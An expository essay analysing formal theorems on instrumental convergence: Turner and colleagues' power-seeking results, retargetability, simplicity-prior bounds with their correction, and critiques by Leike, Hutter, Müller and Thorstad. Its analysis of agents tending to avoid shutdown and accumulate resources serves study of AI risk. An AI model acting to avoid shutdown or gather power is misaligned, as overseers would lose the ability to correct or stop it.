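Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, find a similar dependence in a proposed measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all environments that a program can simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise this average, so it gets the highest possible score if it and the score use the same universal language.

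Leike and Hutter change the language used to define the score but keep the agent the same. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They give this environment a weight of 1 − ε and divide the remaining ε among all environments in the original proportions. AIXI then scores at most ε, while a policy that starts with any other action scores at least 1 − ε. If ε is 1/1,024, this is the ten-bit example with an environment in place of the fixed goal.

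They also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest score in some universal programming language.

Changing the agent's language can be just as harmful. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An agent with this prior follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent keeps following it, even though it would get half of them right by tossing a coin. A language that makes the agent follow the policy unless the expected reward from doing so is below 0.001 needs just ten extra bits to imitate the old language.

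### More data

Changing the language matters less for prediction without actions. When a predictor uses a simplicity prior to guess the next bit of a sequence that a program generates, its number of errors is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the language therefore changes this bound only by a constant. The predictor sees the correct bit after every guess, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs.

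*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) examines how the choice of language affects prediction. Solomonoff prediction starts from a simplicity prior over sequences of bits. After ten zeros, someone who programs in Python would expect another zero, because the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But Neth argues that the second program is shorter in a "gruesome" language, named after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Which program is shorter depends on which operations the language has built in.

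Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. Neth cites Sterkenburg among the philosophers who discuss this reply. Neth accepts the convergence theorem but argues that it doesn't help anyone make predictions in practice. No algorithm computes a Solomonoff prior, so a person or machine would have to use a computable approximation, and different approximations don't always converge.

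More data cannot, even in principle, settle a disagreement about shares of goals, because a share is calculated from the prior, before any data. People who start from different programming languages might come to agree about a particular agent's goal by observing that agent, but they would still disagree about what share of all possible goals favours gathering resources.

It is easy to construct a "gruesome" language, in which some goals that change at a set date have shorter programs than goals that stay the same. Suppose a language has built-in commands for "paperclips until 2050, then staples" and "staples until 2050, then paperclips". A program for plain paperclips then has to test the date and use the first command before 2050 and the second afterward, so it is longer than a program for either of the changing goals. Anyone who objects that this language is unnatural needs a definition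 of "natural" that doesn't already assume which goals should have short programs.

### Choosing a natural language

One proposal is to fix a reference language and allow only languages that it can imitate with a short interpreter. This would exclude an example of Müller's. Given an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million random bits, he defines a new computer that prints the string on input 0 and runs the ordinary computer on whatever follows a 1. The string's probability rises from about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to more than 1/2. The new computer can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the new one, because the interpreter has to contain the string.

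The proposal works less well against the ten-bit example. An interpreter for U in V has to test ten bits, run V if they are all zero, and otherwise return the fixed goal. If that goal has a short program in V, the interpreter may be no longer than interpreters written for real languages. A limit of several hundred bits would allow it, and a limit strict enough to exclude it would probably exclude most real languages too. By the bounds above, the limit would have to be two bits to guarantee that a 90% share remains a majority.

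Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the programs translating to and from a reference language be short, but they object that someone must still choose the reference language. Starting from a gruesome language can give a different set of acceptable languages than starting from Python.

A self-interpreter's length is measured in the language itself, so a language can have a short one simply because it assigns a short string to that program. For example, suppose a universal language reads one bit, then interprets the rest as binary lambda calculus if the bit is 1 and acts as its own interpreter if the bit is 0. Its self-interpreter is one bit long, but it isn't a more natural language for goals than Tromp's. The shortness of the self-interpreter in Tromp's language therefore doesn't show that the language is a good reference.

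### Averages and agreement

Müller tries to avoid choosing one language by averaging over all universal computers, giving less weight to those that are hard to imitate. To find the weights, he feeds a computer random bits. After each bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some other computer would. For instance, the new computer in his million-bit example behaves exactly like the ordinary one after reading a 1. The bits therefore produce a random walk from computer to computer. If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, meaning fixed long-run frequencies for the computers it visits, those frequencies could serve as weights.

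Müller proves that no such distribution exists for the set of all universal computers. He constructs an infinite series of them in which the nth computer reads n bits. Each turns into the next computer in the series unless all the bits it reads are zero, in which case it turns into an ordinary universal computer. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first step, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and it approaches 1 so quickly that the walk has about a 29% chance of following the series forever and never returning to its start.

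Some smaller sets of computers do have long-run frequencies. But Müller shows that renaming the outputs of every computer in such a set produces another set with long-run frequencies, in which the probabilities are attached to different outputs. For goals, a renaming could swap the paperclip goal with the goal of making ten paperclips and otherwise leaving the world alone. Each would then have the other's probability, and nothing in the method favours the original set over the renamed one. Müller proves that his own method cannot remove the dependence on a computer, and he concludes from the renaming argument that every other attempt must fail too.

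Averaging over a short list of languages amounts to choosing another language. An equal average of four languages gives the same weights as a single language in which the first two bits of a program select one of the four and the rest of the program runs in it. If the four shares are 95%, 95%, 95% and 55%, the average is 85%, and the strategy fails Arbital's 90% threshold because of one language.

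A stricter rule would call a strategy convergent only if its share reaches 90% in every language considered. If the rule covers all universal languages, a single goal that doesn't favour a strategy is enough to disqualify it. Using that goal as the fixed goal in the ten-bit example gives a language in which the strategy's share is below 0.1%, however many other goals favour it.

If the rule covers only a list of languages that people use, a strategy with exceptions can pass. Agreement between Python, Lisp and binary lambda calculus would be some evidence that a result doesn't come from one language's quirks. It would be weaker evidence if the programs in all three used the same description of outcomes, since that description also affects which goals have short programs.

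## A majority of permuted goals: the theorems of Turner and colleagues

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function only with its own permutations, so their theorems don't depend on the choice of programming language. They prove that in certain environments, the action that leaves more options open is at least as good as the alternative under at least half of the permutations of any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli later showed when that share can be 90% or more.

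### Options as lists of visits

A policy's visit distribution lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted at the same rate as later rewards. If the visits depend on chance, the list gives their expected values.

To see some examples, take the street from the first section and give the tea house a hall. The agent now spends one step in the hall before it gets its tea, just as it spends one step at the café's counter before it gets coffee or cocoa. At γ = 0.9, the three possible visit distributions are:

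| Policy | Street | Hall | Tea | Counter | Coffee | Cocoa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go for tea | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go for coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go for cocoa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of that state. If tea has reward 0.8 and every other state has reward 0, the first policy has value 6.48 and the others have value 0.

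Turner and colleagues treat these rows as the agent's options. They can ignore any row that is never the single best one, whatever the reward function and discount rate. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between them than by staying in one.

### Power as average attainable value

The paper's title is about power, which Turner and colleagues define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They start with a probability distribution over reward functions and average the best value the agent could get from a state under each of them. They leave out the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

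power = (1−γ)/γ × average of (best attainable value − reward of the present state).

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that has reached the tea can only stay there, so its power is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent at the counter can choose the better of two drinks, so its power is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. With n drinks, its power would be n/(n+1).

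A state's power depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to tea and 0 to everything else, the tea state has power 1 and the counter has power 0. Some distributions give even a shutdown state the most power.

Turner and colleagues show by counterexample that the definition of power does not guarantee that the best policies seek it. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first is best with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Power is an average, so a large gain under a few reward functions can outweigh small losses under many. The share of reward functions under which an action is best does not depend on the size of those gains and losses. Claims about power and claims about shares therefore need separate theorems, and the claims about shares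 are the ones that matter for instrumental convergence.

### The swap

One set of options contains a copy of another if relabelling the states turns the second set into part of the first. Each state must either swap labels with one other state or keep its own. Swapping the hall with the counter and tea with coffee turns the tea row of the table into the coffee row, so the café's options contain a copy of the tea house's.

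The proof that the café wins at least half of every orbit has four steps.

1. Take any reward function for which the tea house is strictly best. The tea row then has some value v, and the coffee and cocoa rows are both worth less.
2. Swap the hall's reward with the counter's, and the tea's reward with the coffee's. The result is another member of the same orbit.
3. The coffee row is now worth v, and the tea row is worth what the coffee row was worth before, which is less than v. The café is therefore strictly best.
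4. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one.

Each member of the orbit that favours the tea house therefore has its own partner that favours the café. For example, if a reward function gives tea 1, coffee 0.5, cocoa 0.2 and the rest 0, its partner gives coffee 1 and tea 0.5. The argument works at every discount rate because the two rows have the same shape. Turner and colleagues also require that the agent can reach the states in each building only by choosing that building at the start. Otherwise a third action might lead to the same states and invalidate the comparison.

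Turner and colleagues define "most" to fit this proof. One action is better than another for most distributions if every distribution's orbit has at least as many members that make the first action more likely to be best as members that make the second more likely to be best. A single reward function counts as a distribution that gives it probability 1, so the definition covers known goals as well as uncertain ones.

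### Why the threshold is one half

The swap gives each exception one partner, so it guarantees only half. If the café stopped selling cocoa, the two buildings would be copies of each other and every orbit would split evenly, apart from ties, so no general theorem for a single copy could have a higher threshold. Because the café does sell cocoa, it has an option that the tea house can't match. Turner and colleagues prove that in such cases some orbits have a strict majority for the larger set.

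The wording has to be "at least as many" rather than "more" because a reward function that gives every state the same reward has no permutation other than itself and makes every action equally good. With ties included, at least half of each orbit ranks the café at least as high as the tea house.

The theorem covers every orbit, so people can apply it without agreeing on one reward distribution. Some might expect rewards to be uniform, while others might expect almost all of them to be zero, with a few large exceptions. If they all think each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states doesn't change their beliefs. Each belief's orbit then has only one member, so all of these people must consider the café at least as likely to be best as the tea house.

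Someone who is 95% sure that the agent wants tea cannot draw that conclusion. The theorem applies to the permutations of that belief, which include being 95% sure that the agent wants coffee. At least half of these permutations favour the café or are neutral, but the person's actual belief may not be in that half. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count all members of an orbit equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They avoid weighing different orbits against each other, but they still need a measure within each orbit.

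Two claims can also each hold for at least half of an orbit without both holding together for at least half of it. In Turner and colleagues' main example, most distributions give a left-hand room more power than shutdown, and most give a right-hand room more power than the left-hand one. They point out that different members of the orbit may make up these two majorities, so it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order.

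### Decision rules that don't maximise

The swap argument relies only on the agent's choice changing when the rewards are swapped, not on the agent picking the best option. Turner and Tadepalli build a more general theory on this observation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In their example, from the video game Pac-Man, going left leads to a ghost, which kills the player, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

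The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under four decision rules. The noisy rule chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to its utility. The last rule chooses at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Highest utility | Lowest utility | Noisy | At least 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
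| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | over 0.999 | 1 |

An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six cases, the same fraction of the orbit (2/3) that favoured the café. An agent that minimises utility also survives in four, because two fruits but only one ghost could have the lowest utility. The noisy rule favours survival in the same four cases where the maximiser survives. Under the last rule, two cases favour survival, none favours the ghost, and four are ties.

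Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a permutation of its input turns every case in which it favours A into one in which it favours B. The input can be a utility function or something else, such as a number from 1 to 6. For example, a rule for playing Pac-Man could run into the ghost only when the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number then makes it avoid the ghost. A rule that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no input changes its choice.

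### From copies to percentages

A single permutation gives each exception one partner. If n permutations turn each exception into n different cases that favour B, and no two exceptions share a partner, then every orbit contains at least n cases that favour B for each one that favours A. This is Turner and Tadepalli's main theorem, and it answers the earlier paper's question of whether a million suitable swaps would imply a stronger tendency than one.

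Let a be the number of exceptions in an orbit. At least n × a members then favour B, and the rest are ties. The exceptions therefore make up at most 1/(n+1) of the orbit, and B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n+1) of it.

| Copies of A in B | Guaranteed share |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 500 | 99.8% |

Reaching Arbital's 90% threshold therefore requires nine copies, just as the café needed nine drinks, if ties count in favour of B. If ties count against B, no number of copies is enough, because all options tie under a constant utility function.

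For expected-utility rules, the environment must contain n separate copies of the smaller set of outcomes, and swapping the smaller set with one copy must leave the others unchanged. In Pac-Man, the smaller set has one outcome, so each fruit is a copy. Similarly, the player has five possible actions for the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that Turner and Tadepalli use as their larger example. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, the other four are copies of "climb down", so the best of those four ranks at least as high as "climb down" in at least 80% of each orbit.

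Counting copies can understate the share of permutations that put the best outcome in the larger set. Suppose A has two outcomes and B has three. B has room for only one separate copy of A, so the theorem guarantees a share of at least one half. But if all five utilities are different, the share is 3/5.

The result also depends on whether the permutation applies to rewards for actions or rewards for outcomes. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down. If a decision rule responds to rewards for actions, most permutations favour one of the other four moves, and the player dies. If it responds to rewards for later outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. The prediction of survival therefore depends on assuming that the agent's goals concern outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over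 actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

### The discount rate

The original street, where the agent could get tea in one step, doesn't satisfy the condition for every discount rate. The tea route visits one state after the street and the coffee route visits two, so no relabelling turns one route into the other.

With independent uniform rewards, the café still does well. It is best when the tea's reward is less than (1−γ) times the counter's reward plus γ times that of the better drink. For a uniform reward, the probability of this is simply the average of the right-hand side:

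(1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The café's share therefore rises steadily from 1/2 to 2/3, the two limits given in the first section. At γ = 0.5 it is 58%.

Individual orbits can have the opposite result. If three of the five states have a reward of 1, one has 0.9 and one has 0, there are 20 ways to arrange these rewards. At γ = 0.5, the tea house is strictly best for 9 of them and the café for 7, with 4 ties. At γ = 1, the café is strictly best for 8 and the tea house for 2, with 10 ties. Looking only at the uniform distribution would have missed this reversal, which is a good reason to require a majority in every orbit.

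Adding the hall restores the guarantee of one half at every discount rate, but not a guarantee of 2/3, because the coffee and cocoa routes both pass through the counter and so aren't separate copies of the tea route. When γ is close to 0, the agent effectively compares the hall with the counter, and each is better about half the time.

At γ = 1, Turner and colleagues assume the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The agent therefore compares only the states or cycles of states in which it could end up, ignoring those it merely passes through. Coffee and cocoa then count as two copies of tea, and the guaranteed share is 2/3. This is why their most widely applicable theorem covers only γ = 1. They say the symmetries they need for every discount rate are hard to satisfy.

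No actual agent has an unlimited future, so it matters whether the results also hold just below γ = 1. For any one reward function, the best policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the rewards. On the original street, the agent preferred coffee when γ was above 0.8. If tea had reward 0.999 instead of 0.8, γ would have to be above 0.999. So no single discount rate below 1 is close enough for every reward function.

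Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a conjecture that actions' probabilities of being optimal reach an "ordinal equilibrium" as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Presumably this means that the ranking of actions by probability stops changing. This must be true for any two actions whose probabilities differ in the limit, because the probabilities converge. The hard cases are ties in the limit, where the order could in principle keep switching. Other conjectures in the thesis concern how power varies with the discount rate.

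The claim that agents with γ close to 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of others is also a conjecture. Turner and colleagues present it as an extrapolation from their theorems, in which resources don't appear.

### Which environments qualify

Avoiding shutdown is the clearest application. If the model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, every other state where the agent could stay forever counts as a separate copy of it. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals in every orbit rank some other ending at least as high as shutdown when γ = 1. Turner and colleagues estimate that Pac-Man can reach thousands of possible endings if he stays alive. Their other examples have regular layouts, such as three similar rooms. Relabelling the rooms gives two copies of the endings in any one room, so at least 2/3 of the goals in every orbit rank some ending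 in the other two rooms at least as high as any ending in that one.

Critics have objected that the paper gives no simple description of the environments that qualify, and that exact copies are rare in environments that involve chance. Suppose one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random and the final screen shows its position. Running into a nearby ghost still leads to a particular "game over" screen with certainty, but a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular screen. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

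The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so most goals might still favour survival in this version of the game. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet, and they leave the case of "almost similar" sets of options to future work. A small departure from symmetry may not matter, but a large one can reverse the result. In the café example from the first section, letting a coin toss pick the drink reduced the share of goals favouring the café from 2/3 to 1/3, for goals with the values 1, 0.9 and 0.

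A second difficulty is that the γ = 1 theorem describes where agents end up, not which action they take next. Suppose a one-way road has five stops, the last of which is shutdown, and the agent can stay at any stop or move on. If all the rewards are different, each stop is the best place to end up for 1/5 of permutations, so only 1/5 favour ending in shutdown. But 4/5 favour leaving the first stop, which has the most power because it keeps every option open, and moving towards shutdown.

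Turner and colleagues require a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of endings before they draw a conclusion about the next action. The road has no such fork, because the agent can reach the later stops whether it waits first or moves on immediately. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, but they support this with examples rather than a survey of environments.

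All of these counts also depend on representing shutdown as a single state, which a later section examines.

### Do permutations predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects that even if an environment qualifies, we can infer little about how any particular agent will behave from what holds for a majority of permutations, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

His example uses the main environment from the paper, in which an agent can shut itself down or enter a left-hand or right-hand room. Shutdown has value 3, the two states in the left-hand room have value 2, the two in the right-hand room have value 1, and the starting point and the two entrances have value 0. With these values, the agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 2s sends it to the left-hand room, and swapping the 3 with one of the 1s sends it to the right-hand room.

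These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. At γ = 1, shutdown is the only best ending for 321 of them (19%), so the majority does exist. Thorstad argues that this majority doesn't make the agent lucky to have the values it has, because it would be lucky only if its training could easily have produced one of the other arrangements.

He compares the agent to himself when he could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He gives helping a value of 1 and robbing −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are also possible, 3/4 of the permutations favour a crime. With 500 possible crimes, 99.8% would, but his own chance of committing one would hardly change.

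Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this strong objection to reading the shares as probabilities. They write that we have prior information about reward functions, since designers usually try to specify good ones, but that it may still be hard to find the permutations without bad incentives.

The best reply to Thorstad draws on Turner and Tadepalli, who apply retargetability to the training process instead of the finished agent. The permutations are then different settings of the reward that designers give during training. A useful training method has to respond to these settings, because a method that always produced the same behaviour would be of little use for other tasks. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, whatever rewards the designers assign to the items in the game. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch the key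 in the first room or a sword several rooms away, depending on which carries the larger reward. The same method would therefore produce the alternative goals if it were given different rewards, which answers Thorstad's worry that these goals could not easily have come about.

But the reply has two gaps. Turner and Tadepalli say they are speculating that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, and they note that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues it. The reply also counts every setting equally, although designers choose settings on purpose. Picking out one permutation in 501 takes about nine bits of information, or roughly one character of text, so a share of 99.8% doesn't by itself make a safe goal hard to specify. The difficulty would have to come from designers not knowing which settings are safe, or from training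 that doesn't give the agent the goal they chose, and the theorems don't model either.

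## The bound for simple goals and its correction

The majorities in the previous section count every permutation of a goal equally. Readers of Turner's work asked what would happen if simple goals counted for more, as they do under a simplicity prior. Some hoped that only contrived goals would make an agent seek power, so that nearly all the weight would fall on harmless ones. In 2021 Turner posted a theorem meant to rule this out by giving power-seeking goals a minimum weight relative to the others. He later corrected his account of how large that minimum is.

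In the theorem, a goal is power-seeking if it makes the action with more options strictly better than the alternative. In the street example, that action is going to the café. The "others" are goals that make the alternative strictly better. Goals that produce a tie belong to neither group.

### Deriving the bound

The original street has five states: 1 is the street, 2 is tea, 3 is the counter, 4 is coffee and 5 is cocoa. A goal is a program that takes a state's number `s` and returns a reward. Let γ be 1, so only the drinks matter, and let φ be the permutation that swaps tea and coffee. The derivation has four steps.

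1. As in the previous section's proof, φ gives every goal that strictly favours the tea house its own partner, which strictly favours the café.
2. Take any program for a tea-house goal. Applying φ to the state's number before the program reads it gives a program for the partner goal. The new program is longer by K(φ) + c bits, where K(φ) is the length of the shortest program for φ, and c is the length of the code that joins the two parts.
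3. Under a simplicity prior, these extra bits multiply the weight by 2 to the power of −(K(φ) + c).
4. Adding up the weights of all the partners counts nothing twice, because the partners are all different. Therefore

weight of power-seeking goals ≥ 2^(−(K(φ) + c)) × weight of the others.

The same reasoning gave the bound on translating between two programming languages, but here the extra code translates one goal into another within a single language.

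In Python, `return s==2` rewards only tea. Replacing `s` with `{2:4,4:2}.get(s,s)` swaps 2 and 4 and leaves other values unchanged, so the new program rewards coffee. The replacement adds 17 characters, or 136 bits, so the theorem guarantees the coffee goal only about 1/10⁴¹ of the tea goal's weight. But `return s==4` also rewards coffee and is the same length as the tea program. The bound is so low because it is based on only one way of writing each partner.

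Turner called the bound loose and wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if it was too low by several orders of magnitude.

### The constant that depended on the environment

Turner originally claimed that the exponent was a "reasonably small" constant, the same for every environment. He argued that a program can find φ by brute force. It goes through all permutations of the states, checks each one against the conditions of the power-seeking theorem, and stops at the first that passes. The code for this search is short and doesn't change between environments.

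The problem lies in checking whether a permutation passes, because the program needs data on which actions lead from which states to which others. Turner's sketch supplied this data as an input and left its length out of the total, but Kolmogorov complexity has to include that length. If inputs weren't counted, every string would have almost no complexity, because a very short program can print whatever it receives.

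The missing description of the environment can be long. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, four actions in each state and no randomness. A plain list of where each action leads has 4,000 entries of about 10 bits each, or about 40,000 bits in total. A regular environment may have a much shorter description, but no single constant is large enough for all environments.

The commenter Ofer raised the objection in the discussion of one of Turner's later posts. Someone had asked whether the results would hold under a simplicity prior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that the numbers would change but the conclusion probably wouldn't. He argued that every goal that doesn't lead to power-seeking has N counterparts that do, each more complex by at most a small constant.

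Ofer objected that a program needs about log₂ N bits to pick out one of N partners, so each partner gets at most about 1/N of the original goal's weight, and all N together can't outweigh that goal. Shah accepted this and added a term for log N, but he still expected power-seeking to be at worst a little less probable than the alternative. Ofer then objected to the remaining constant because it includes a representation of the entire environment. He argued that the constant would be well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment.

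Shah replied, "Yes, good point. I retract the original claim." He still thought similar results were likely in practice, but considered the case weaker than before. In the same thread, Turner defended the argument as "gesturing at something useful" even if it took more bits. But in his correction to the 2021 post, Turner concedes Ofer's point, writing that the constant "is not actually MDP-independent" and that the bound is weaker for more complex environments.

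The inequality itself is still correct. The error was in the claim that K(φ) is small whatever the environment.

### What the bound guarantees

If the extra code is b bits long, power-seeking goals have at least 1/(2ᵇ + 1) of the combined weight of the two groups.

| Extra bits, K(φ) + c | Weight of power-seeking goals relative to the others, at least | Guaranteed share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
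| 1 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| 100 | about 8 in 10³¹ | about 8 in 10³¹ |
| 40,000 | about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁴¹ | about 1 in 10¹²⁰⁴¹ |

Even if the swap added nothing to a goal's description length, the guaranteed probability would be only one half, as it was when all permutations counted equally. Any added length lowers the guarantee, so the theorem can't establish a majority, let alone Arbital's 90%. Turner described the result as showing that power-seeking has a "non-negligible" probability. That is a fair description of one in a million if the event is a catastrophe, but not of 8 in 10³¹, even after a correction of several orders of magnitude.

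Turner had another argument for taking the result seriously. Suppose the bound is nearly exact, and power-seeking goals have only a millionth of the weight. Applying φ to every goal then produces a new prior that gives power-seeking goals at least 99.9999% of the weight, ignoring ties. That is troubling if φ is a mistake someone might make when specifying a reward. But the new prior is also the simplicity prior of a language in which the names for tea and coffee are swapped. Showing danger would require evidence that designers make this kind of mistake, and swapping two states throughout an otherwise correct goal is an odd mistake.

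### Can half of all permutations be complex?

In his correction, Turner suggested a repair but did not work it out. He wrote that at least half of the permutations of any goal favour power-seeking, "and they surely can't all be high-complexity permutations!" No published version of this repair seems to exist. The calculations below, which are not Turner's or his commenters', assume that the environment has d states numbered from 1 to d, that goals are programs that take a state's number as input, and that a goal's weight includes every program for it, not only the shortest.

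More than half of all permutations of d states have a complexity of at least log₂(d!) − 1 bits, because there are d! permutations and fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits. For 1,000 states, this bound is about 8,528 bits. Counting alone does not rule out that these complex permutations are the ones that favour power-seeking.

But the environment determines which permutations favour power-seeking, and in the cases the theorem covers, some of them are simple. The Python program above contained the numbers 2 and 4, without searching for φ or including any information about why those numbers were right. A program can likewise hard-code φ in any environment, either by giving its position in a list of all d! permutations or, if φ swaps just two states, by naming the pair.

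| States | Bits to give a position among all permutations | Bits to name one pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 6 |
| 100 | 525 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | about 18.5 million | 39 |

The program must also encode d, which determines where the position ends. A simple code does this in about 2 log₂ d bits, or 19 bits for 1,000 states. The rest of the code has a fixed length. None of these parts depends on which moves the environment allows, so there is a bound that depends only on the number of states.

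The guaranteed weight depends heavily on the method. Naming a position among all permutations of 100 states already lowers it to 2⁻⁵²⁵. Naming a pair takes far fewer bits, and is enough for the shutdown example at γ = 1 when the agent can reach some other state with certainty and stay there. With 1,000 states, the pair and the number of states together take 38 bits, which guarantees a weight of about 1 in 270 billion before subtracting anything for the fixed code.

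Searching can still give the shorter description in a large environment with simple rules. In a game with 2²⁰⁰ possible screens and rules that take up 100,000 bits, a position among all permutations of the screens would need about 3 × 10⁶² bits, so a search that includes the rules is much shorter. Naming a pair of screens is shorter than both, at 399 bits. K(φ) is never much more than the length of the shortest description.

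Turner's suggestion works better if one adds up the contributions of all the permutations instead of looking for a simple one. Each permutation named by its position contributes only about 1/d! of the original goal's weight. But at least d!/2 of them favour power-seeking, so together they contribute about half of that weight, reduced further by the bits needed for stating d and for the fixed code. This holds for goals whose permutations produce no ties. The number of permutations offsets their individual complexity. For 1,000 states, the total penalty is about 21 bits plus the fixed code: 19 to state d, one because only half the permutations count, and at most one for rounding the length of the position up to a whole number of bits.

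Ofer's point about N partners also limits this method. In a language where no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all the ways to name a permutation add up to at most 1. The partners built from one goal therefore can't together outweigh that goal, however many permutations favour power-seeking. Adding them up greatly improves the bound, but it can't produce a majority either.

The assumption that states are numbered also matters. If a goal's program receives camera images instead, one that uses positions must first assign numbers to the images, and the code for that may repeat much of the environment's description, whereas a program that swaps a pair only has to recognise two images.

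### Bounds without a swap

A lower bound of about the same size doesn't require permutations. If the power-seeking action is the only way to reach some state, a program that rewards only that state, such as `return s==4`, is a power-seeking goal. With 1,000 states, such a program needs about 19 bits for the state's number, plus some fixed code. Its weight is a lower bound on the total weight of power-seeking goals, and the total weight of the other goals can't exceed 1. Turner gave a similar argument in the thread with Ofer, using goals that reward one action at one particular time.

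This also answers another commenter's question about how power-seeking goals compare with goals that match human values. The commenter assumed that the theorem's constant was about 15 bits and that the simplest goal was at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest human-compatible one. The simplest power-seeking goal would then be at least 5 bits simpler than any human-compatible goal. Turner replied that the conclusion seemed plausible but the argument needed work, since the simplest goal probably gives every state the same reward and so makes every action optimal. With the corrected constant, the 5-bit margin disappears. But `return s==4` is surely shorter than any program that captures human values, so the comparison holds without the theorem.

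The swap adds a separate comparison for each goal. We can infer little from the short program `return s==4` about goals that take 10,000 bits to write. The swap also pairs each of those goals with another, and the extra length is the same as for a short goal.

Adding a minus sign can sometimes do this with a shorter description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses an opposite reward function in a related problem, working out what people want from how they act. The paper explains behaviour by a reward function together with a "planner", a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. It proves that, in a "reasonable" computer language, every such explanation of a human's behaviour has a counterpart of comparable complexity with the opposite reward function. For example, an agent that minimises the negative of a reward behaves exactly like one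 that maximises the reward.

If the planner stays the same and only the reward changes sign, the behaviour changes. Suppose the tea house offers one option, worth strictly more than everything the café offers. Changing the sign makes that option worth strictly less than everything the café offers. So every tea-house goal again has its own café partner, and the program needs no information about the environment to produce it. This works at every discount rate. It also works in the version of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost, where the swap failed, as long as running into a ghost always leads to the same final screen.

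In Python, negating a goal can add a single character, as in `return -paperclips`, or three characters (24 bits) if the goal needs brackets, as in `return -(s==2)`. For goals written as a single expression, the guaranteed share is therefore about 1 in 17 million in any environment. Negating a longer program takes more code, but the length of that added code doesn't depend on the environment either.

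The method fails if the smaller set contains more than one option. Suppose the tea house also serves mint tea, and a goal assigns 1 to tea, 0 to mint tea and values in between to the café's drinks. Reversing the goal's sign makes mint tea best, so the agent still goes to the tea house.

### Goals that survive training

All of these bounds concern goals drawn directly from a simplicity prior, but training would discard many of those goals. The LessWrong post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* models this by keeping only the goals that satisfy a "proxy condition", such as doing well in training, and considers the probability that the result is catastrophic. A bound based on partners doesn't carry over to this setting, because a goal can pass the condition when its partner fails. For example, training that rewards an agent for getting tea would keep the tea goal and discard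 its coffee partner.

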